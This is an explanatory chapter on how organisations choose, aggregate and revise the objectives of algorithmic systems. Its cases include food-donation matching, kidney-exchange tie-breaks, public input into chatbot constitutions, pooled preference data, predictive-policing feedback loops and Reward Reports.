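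Some voting rules are still better than others despite Arrow's theorem. Majority voting works well when the options lie along a line, such as from smaller to larger budgets, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that use the strength of people's preferences, but those rules require comparing how strongly different people feel. Developers therefore can't get an objective from a survey of rankings alone. They also have to choose a rule for combining the rankings and be able to defend it.

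### Food donations in Pittsburgh

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) took a real organisation through all three steps in *WeBuildAI*. The organisation, 412 Food Rescue, is a Pittsburgh non-profit that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. A dispatcher chooses a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry, for each donation, and a volunteer delivers it. On busy days a dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations. A fifth of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to remember the places they had used recently.

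The organisation wanted software that would reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread the food more evenly. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving but may leave poorer neighbourhoods with less. Lee and colleagues asked the stakeholders how to balance less driving against a more even spread of food.

The 23 participants were the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. They had responded to an email and earned $10 an hour. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions, which were spread over a year. The families who ate the food did not take part. 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues thought the families knew too little about the delivery process to judge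 its effects on everyone else. Staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, local poverty, the number of weeks since their last donation and other factors. A program used the answers to train a linear model, which multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules. They later compared the two models and chose the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten people chose the trained model and five chose their own rules.

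The same person sometimes expressed different views under the two methods. One employee's answers to the paired questions gave a lot of weight to travel time, because the questions reminded her of her daily work. When she wrote rules, she favoured poor areas. She eventually chose the trained model because she found it more practical. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rules, although they matched only 76% of his answers to new questions and the trained model matched 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles, not from a series of individual choices. If he is right, a model's accuracy in predicting someone's choices is not always the best measure of how well it represents them.

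For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. All but one of the participants who discussed the voting thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average they gave the employees 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each of the three employees therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, and each participant from a recipient organisation had 3. The employees worked for the organisation that wanted the software, but the other groups had agreed to give them nearly half the votes because they knew the whole operation.

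Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule because it is simple and works well even when the models represent people's views imperfectly, but people can manipulate it. In the earlier example, the three supporters of A could pretend to rank the plans A, C, B. A would then win with 6 points, against 5 for C and 4 for B. The researchers think this is unlikely in Pittsburgh because each model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. That is plausible for most participants, but a small food pantry could still exaggerate how much it values sending food to small organisations.

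*WeBuildAI* tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated over five months in 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Stakeholders' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
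| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without longer drives. Choosing recipients at random spread the food more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32, so 412 Food Rescue did not need its stakeholders' advice to even out donations. The stakeholders' influence is clearer in the share of food going to poor areas, since random choice would have sent food to much the same mix of areas as the dispatchers did. The test excluded organisations that were closed or couldn't take a type of food, but in real use a pantry may also refuse a donation, or no volunteer may want the trip. The researchers planned to try the system in practice next.

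Participants said the process made them trust the algorithm and the organisation more, with one partial exception. A volunteer who cared most about poverty and access to food trusted the organisation less after seeing that the employees' models gave these factors little weight. The employees had assumed that volunteers mainly wanted short trips, but they learned that some volunteers' models gave the recipients' needs just as much weight.

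### Who should get a kidney

A poor decision in Pittsburgh might delay a pantry's bread by a week, but researchers have also used similar methods for decisions about who gets an organ. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. For example, two patients may each be able to swap with the same third patient, who can swap with only one of them.

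Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked the public how to break such ties. They first asked 100 people online which characteristics a policy for allocating kidneys should and should not consider. Age was the most popular, with 80 people saying it should be considered and 10 saying it should not, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, came second, and general health came third. Only 18 people suggested considering whether a patient had dependents, and the researchers left that out of the next stage.

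Another 289 people then saw every possible pair of eight invented patients and chose one from each pair. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. People chose the otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of his comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission in 6%.

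Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into scores using the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models. The first patient scored 1 and the next 0.24. The scores reflect how reliably people choose one patient over another, so a slight preference that everyone shares would produce a large gap. The gap therefore doesn't mean that people consider the first patient's life four times as important. The software made nearly the same matches when the researchers kept the order of the patients but made the scores almost equal, so the size of the gap mattered little here.

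The tie-breaks had a large effect on which patients were matched. In simulations of an exchange over five years, the software matched about 62% of patients with or without them. But with the tie-breaks, it matched patients of the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as those of the bottom-ranked type. Almost all the difference was among patients who are hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange. The respondents were online workers who might not represent the public, and they had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. A real policy would also need input from patients, donors and surgeons.

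Even the right stakeholders may answer the same question differently at different times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants did this in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. In one hard case, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had waited 5 years for a kidney, while patient B would gain 20 years and had waited 7. The patients also differed in weight, dependents and the hours they could work after the transplant. Participants chose A 63% of the time.

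In the larger of the two studies, which analysed answers from 52 people, participants made their usual choice about 99% of the time in easy cases but only 86% to 88% of the time in hard ones. Only five people never changed an answer. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that they weren't being careless. They changed their minds most often about patients whom they seemed to value almost equally. The doctor might do the same when two classifiers are almost equally good.

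Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. Two linear models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs of patients. Some of the disagreement comes from training each model on at most 60 answers, since models trained on the answers of a perfectly consistent rule agreed on only 89%. The rest suggests that the way people chose changed a little between sessions.

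Inconsistent answers are a bigger problem for a model of one person than for a large survey. Suppose 55 of 100 people usually favour patient A, 45 usually favour B, and everyone departs from their usual choice 15% of the time. On average, A will get 55 × 0.85 + 45 × 0.15 = 53.5 votes. The majority shrinks, but A should still win more often than not. Asking each person several times would help if the changes are random. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the possibility that some are not. If someone changes her answer because she has thought harder about the question, she wants the system to use the new answer, and averaging it with her old ones would misrepresent her.

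### Public input into a chatbot's rules

Language models act in too many situations for anyone to ask stakeholders about each one, so some companies write general principles for a model's behaviour and train the model to follow them. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles called the constitution. A model then uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and these judgements supply the reward for further training. The public can influence the model by helping to write the principles.

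In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what an AI system should aim for. The participants roughly represented the population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis also identified two groups of participants who voted alike.

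Anthropic selected statements that both groups supported, using a score that multiplies the share of each group that agrees. Suppose 90% of a group of 700 people agree with one statement, but only 30% of the other 300 do. Overall, 72% agree, and the score is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement that 70% of each group supports has slightly less support overall but a score of 0.49, so it ranks higher. This protects the smaller group from rules that it dislikes and is a good way to find common ground. But it can't settle a contested goal, because it left out the statements on which the groups disagreed most, including one about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences.

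About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in a test of nine kinds of social stereotype. The experiment compared whole constitutions, so it isn't clear which principles caused the difference in bias. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

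OpenAI used a survey to check a rulebook it had already written, the Model Spec. In the survey, published in August 2025, about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and gave their reasons. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two sets of rankings, which mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted changes, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let the model write political material tailored to particular people, but OpenAI kept its restriction because of the risk of large-scale political targeting.

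The two companies then took different approaches. In January 2026 OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset of sensitive questions with criteria that members of the public wrote for judging the answers. The same month Anthropic published a new constitution of about 23,000 words. Its staff wrote the document and took comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but did not put it to a public vote. A long document that includes the reasoning behind its guidance may guide a model better than a list of short rules, but it would be much harder to assemble from statements that people vote on one at a time.

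### What pooled comparisons hide

Most of the human judgements that influence a chatbot come from the people who compare its answers during training. These people don't formally vote, but developers usually pool their comparisons and fit one reward model to all of them. Pooling the comparisons this way is also a voting rule, even if the developers don't think of it as one.

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that fitting a single score to each answer ranks the answers as the Borda rule would. This holds when people's choices depend on something missing from the reward model's inputs, such as their values or circumstances, and every pair is equally common in the data. If each of the five voters compares every pair of plans, A wins 6 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2, which are also their Borda scores. The Bradley-Terry formula gives B the highest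 score and predicts that A will beat B only 42% of the time, although 60% of the voters prefer A to B.

Nobody in this example is unsure or careless, but the fitted scores do not show that there are two camps. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that judges may disagree because of their expertise, their culture or the norms of their field, and that averaging their labels discards information a system may need to act well.

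Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer. Suppose every judge gives one answer 5 out of 10, while half the judges give another answer 10 and the rest give it 0. Both answers average 5, but only the second has a wide range. They tried their method on comparisons in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The method detected the conflict, and scoring each answer by the low end of its range made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around safety training.

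Using the low end is cautious, but it lets whoever dislikes an answer most decide its score. In a 2024 paper, Vincent Conitzer, who also worked on both kidney studies, and his co-authors argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide such questions openly, including who gives feedback and in what form. Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by giving each user the answer they prefer. That works for a chatbot's tone, but not for allocating a kidney, which can go to only one patient.

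### Consultation without power

Critics object that an organisation can do all this well and still leave its stakeholders with no power. Mona Sloane and three colleagues warned in 2020 of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They distinguish three kinds of participation: work, such as labelling images; consultation; and justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real share of control. Abeba Birhane and colleagues argued in 2022 that participation should benefit the people who take part. They give the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. Its community recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days to build language tools, and the broadcaster kept control of the recordings instead of handing them to a technology company.

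Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that practice varies widely and lacks shared principles. Most projects consult people about their preferences, and few let them decide what a system is for or whether to build it.

The projects described here mostly fit that pattern. The kidney surveys changed nothing for real patients, which was reasonable for a test of a method. Participants in OpenAI's survey could change the wording of a rulebook if the company agreed. Members of the American public wrote a whole constitution, but it was for a research model, and one of its principles reached a product. Participants in Pittsburgh had much more influence, because they chose the weights in the objective and each group's share of the votes, though the dispatcher sees the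 algorithm's top twelve suggestions and makes the final choice. None of these groups could have stopped its project, and neither could Amsterdam's council of welfare clients, which told the city that it opposed scoring applicants at all.

Defenders of consultation can reply that giving participants more power is not always fairer. A thousand Americans have no obvious right to set rules for a chatbot used worldwide. A company that is legally responsible for harm also has a reason to keep a veto, and OpenAI's decision on political targeting may well have protected people who weren't in the survey. Full participation also takes time. Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation can reasonably design an algorithm on its own if everyone already agrees on the measure, such as the shortest drive for volunteers. They recommend direct control when the system depends on people's trust or a community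 already governs itself.

This is a good defence of limited consultation, but it doesn't justify vague promises to participants. An organisation that keeps a veto can say so before consulting anyone, list the decisions that are open, and explain why it rejects each proposal it turns down. OpenAI did some of this when it explained why it had rejected changes that participants favoured. Without such explanations, participants can't tell whether their answers made any difference.

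The people who most need influence over a system may also have the least. If 412 Food Rescue's volunteers dislike the algorithm, they can stop driving, and a shop can give its bread to someone else, so the organisation has a reason to listen to them even if they have no vote. A family that relies on the food pantry may have nowhere else to go, and no model in the algorithm was trained on what such families want. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in the next version.

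## Revising an objective after deployment

If 412 Food Rescue adds clients' views to its algorithm, it will change an objective that its other stakeholders have already agreed on. Even an organisation that consulted everyone at the start may need to revise its objective later, because the right objective can change after launch.

A navigation app might minimise each driver's travel time. While few people use it, a shortcut through a quiet suburb saves them five minutes. But *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes how routing software helped to clog suburban roads in Los Gatos, a Californian town, by sending more drivers down a shortcut than it could carry. The users might also change, for instance if drivers of lorries too wide for narrow streets start using the app. Residents might report false accidents to send the traffic elsewhere.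 And after a car hits a child, the town may come to care more about quiet streets than about drivers' travel time.

Traffic data could show the jams, the stuck lorries and the false reports, but someone would have to ask the town's residents to learn that their values had changed.

### How patrols create their own evidence

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that the police can patrol there. It can alter the data it learns from in four steps:

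1. The software ranks areas by the crimes in police records.
2. The police send more patrols to the areas at the top.
3. Officers discover and record offences there that they would have missed without the extra patrols.
4. The software learns from the new records and ranks the same areas higher still.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) simulated this feedback loop for drug crime in Oakland, California. Health survey data suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor, on the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. They then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes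 to its data. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the areas it had already targeted.

According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crime because the police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys provide a separate measure of drug use, and that their argument applies to any model trained on uncorrected police records. PredPol's choice of crimes still matters, because victims of car theft usually call the police whether or not their street is patrolled, so the feedback loop should be weaker for that crime.

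*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of red and black balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball for one in area B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

If areas A and B have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of the officer's time is equally likely, so luck in the first few weeks has a lasting effect. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime.

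The shift towards B could take a very long time. If both areas start with the same number of records and nobody deletes any, then, ignoring chance, A's records must grow more than three-billion-fold before B gets 90% of the patrols. The shift is much faster if the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas, removing 1% of the records each day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share rose towards 100% over 1,000 days.

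Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, since they enter the records no matter where the officer is sent. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier area about 60% of the patrols, which is close to correct. But the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, and there is considerable evidence that they don't.

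The police can also correct the data without changing the software. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and a tenth of patrols in each area find a crime. The records will contain 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each discovered crime with a probability equal to its area's share of patrols. That removes 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, leaving 9 in each. This correction stops the feedback loop, but it would not help if officers searched people more aggressively in A, because each patrol there would then find more crime.

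Replacing the software with people might not break the loop either, because analysts often work from the same records. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders studied Los Angeles and found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the places to patrol.

### A revision procedure

Gilbert and colleagues propose the Reward Report, a document that records what a system optimises and why, and that its owners keep updating. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes it as a companion to datasheets, which document data, and model cards, which document models. A Reward Report's six sections cover basic details of the system, the purpose of the objective, the people and institutions involved, the technical implementation, the tests, and plans for maintenance.

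Suppose a city wants software to direct its burglary patrols. The table uses the main ideas of a Reward Report and adds a comparison group, which is not a standard item in these reports.

| Step | What the city writes down |
|---|---|
| Record the goal and the rejected proxies | The goal is fewer burglaries. The software uses burglaries that residents report. The city rejected arrests because they depend on where officers go. |
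| Track an outcome the system does not optimise | A yearly survey asks households whether anyone has burgled them, even if they did not tell the police. |
| Keep a comparison group | In a fifth of districts, chosen at random, the police plan patrols as they did before. |
| Set a stopping condition | The city will switch the software off after two years unless burglary in the survey is at least 5% lower in the software's districts than in the others. |
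| Name who may change the objective | The elected police board may change it after a public hearing. The vendor may not. |

If the city doesn't record why it rejected arrests as a measure, later staff might adopt them because arrest data arrive sooner than survey results. Gilbert and colleagues call a measure like the survey an oversight metric and ask designers to explain why it is not part of the reward. One good reason is that the city would lose its independent check if the software were rewarded for survey results.

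Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that tracking everything can overwhelm engineers with false alarms. If 20 independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one is 64%. Staff who investigate a false alarm most months may stop taking alarms seriously. The city would do better to choose a few measures and decide beforehand how large a change should cause concern.

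The comparison group shows what would have happened anyway. If burglary falls from 50 to 45 per 1,000 homes in both groups of districts, the software probably didn't cause the fall. The comparison is imperfect because burglars may move from one district to the next, but without it the city might credit the software with a fall that had another cause.

The city should set the stopping condition before launch because afterwards people have money and reputations to protect. They may also judge a correction by the measure it is meant to correct, as Facebook did with "meaningful social interactions". Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and designed to learn from users' feedback. In it, they ask which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public use. They also wrote reports for a game-playing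 system, a film recommender and traffic control. These examples show that the form suits very different systems, but not that owners who fill it in make better decisions.

### A channel for dissent

A burglary survey would not reveal that residents object to being watched. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that developers need a channel for dissent, meaning feedback that challenges the basis on which people agreed to a system's design. A driver who reports a wrong turn to a navigation app helps it pursue its objective, whereas a resident who says the app should not send strangers past a school at all is questioning that objective.

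The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson regards dissent as the form of feedback particular to modern democracies. On this view, a law is partly an experiment, and the people who live under it are often the first to learn that it has gone wrong, so officials may never find out if those people can't object.

Dobbe and colleagues distinguish between exit, which means leaving a system, and voice, which means trying to change it. Someone who dislikes a navigation app can delete it, and the company may notice. But people who live beside a shortcut the app recommends never installed it, and residents of a heavily patrolled district can't opt out of the patrols. They need voice because they have no practical exit. Dobbe and colleagues also want developers to keep the option of not building a system if people still disagree.

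A channel for dissent does not settle who is right. Dobbe and colleagues recognise that including more people makes decisions harder to reach, and well-organised groups may use the channel more than others. A city could reduce this imbalance by letting any resident raise an objection and requiring the police board to answer it publicly, however many people raised it. Reward Reports offer a stronger channel, in which a named group of stakeholders can demand an audit.

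### Do organisations revise their objectives?

The best available counts are of systems that governments stopped rather than revised. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Of these, 31 were already in use, 9 had been piloted or tested, and 3 were still in development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that seemed to come before any use.

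| Factor in the decision (a system can have several) | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including bans by city councils | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Redden and colleagues use "effectiveness" to mean whether a system did what its designers intended. Many of these systems therefore seem to have failed to meet their designers' goals, but the count doesn't show how often officials decided that the goals themselves were wrong. It also doesn't show how common cancellation is, because nobody knows how many similar systems are still running. The researchers found their cases through experts and public documents, so they probably missed systems that agencies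 dropped quietly.

Some agencies stopped using a system after a planned evaluation. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried a predictive policing system called PRECOBS for four years, commissioned an independent review and decided not to continue. Other agencies stopped only under much more pressure. Australia's "robodebt" system sent thousands of people incorrect demands to repay benefits and left them to prove they did not owe the money. It ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, after a campaign by residents and a critical review by the department's inspector general.

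*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) also examines outside pressure, analysing 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. The campaigns against these algorithms went through six phases, often more than once: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. People must learn that a system exists and work out what is wrong with it before they can spread the word and negotiate with its owner. Secrecy can therefore block a campaign at the start. Since every case ended in abandonment, the study can't show how many campaigns fail.

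Some systems stay in use with a new objective. YouTube and Facebook have changed their metrics repeatedly, and the maker of the care-management algorithm helped to test a label that included health. The platforms could test a change on some of their users and had commercial reasons to do so, but a welfare office may lack both the means to run such a test and a commercial reason to run it.

### What the law requires

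Canada's federal government has had rules on automated decisions since 2019. The 2023 version, quoted by Shen and colleagues, requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule to guard against unintended results. Departments must also publish information on how well their systems meet the programme's objectives, which would help outsiders argue for a revision.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and public benefits, to prepare technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include what the system is designed to optimise for, along with the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to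 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A company could comply with the documentation rule by stating clearly that it optimises a poor proxy. Regulators can see the documentation, but the Act does not generally require companies to publish it, so a rejected job applicant may never learn what the system was designed to select for. Even a regulator with all the documents may find the objective hard to judge because, as Shen and colleagues note, researchers still lack a good way to measure how well a technical objective matches a policy goal for many kinds of system.

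### Political interference and moving targets

A critic might answer that objectives should be hard to change. A minister could alter one before an election, or a manager with bad results could switch to a measure that makes them look better. If the measure keeps changing, nobody can tell whether the system is improving.

Interference is a real risk, but it can be hard to distinguish from accountability. New Zealand's Minister of Social Development dropped plans to use predictions of child abuse after critics raised concerns. Supporters of the plans might call that interference, while opponents might say the minister was doing the job. Making the objective permanent doesn't remove politics, because it preserves the choices of whoever held power when the objective was set.

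Dividing the authority is a better protection. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses interest rates to meet it. Similarly, the police board could choose the goal while analysts choose the proxy, with each publishing its reasons. If changes apply only from the following year, nobody can replace this year's measure after seeing this year's results.

The survey mostly solves the problem of comparing results when the proxy changes. Suppose the city switches the software from counting reported burglaries to weighting them by the value of what was stolen. The software's scores before and after the switch are not comparable, but the city can still compare the survey's burglary rate per 1,000 homes. It can also calculate both scores for a year to see how they differ. Keeping the same proxy would not guarantee a fair comparison either. In the urn model,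 recorded crime can rise in one area just because officers go there more often.

Some comparisons will still be impossible. If residents decide that they care about how often the police stop innocent people, and nobody has recorded this, the city can't tell whether the software made such stops more or less common. It can start recording police stops now and continue the burglary survey, so that residents can see what they gain or give up under the new objective.
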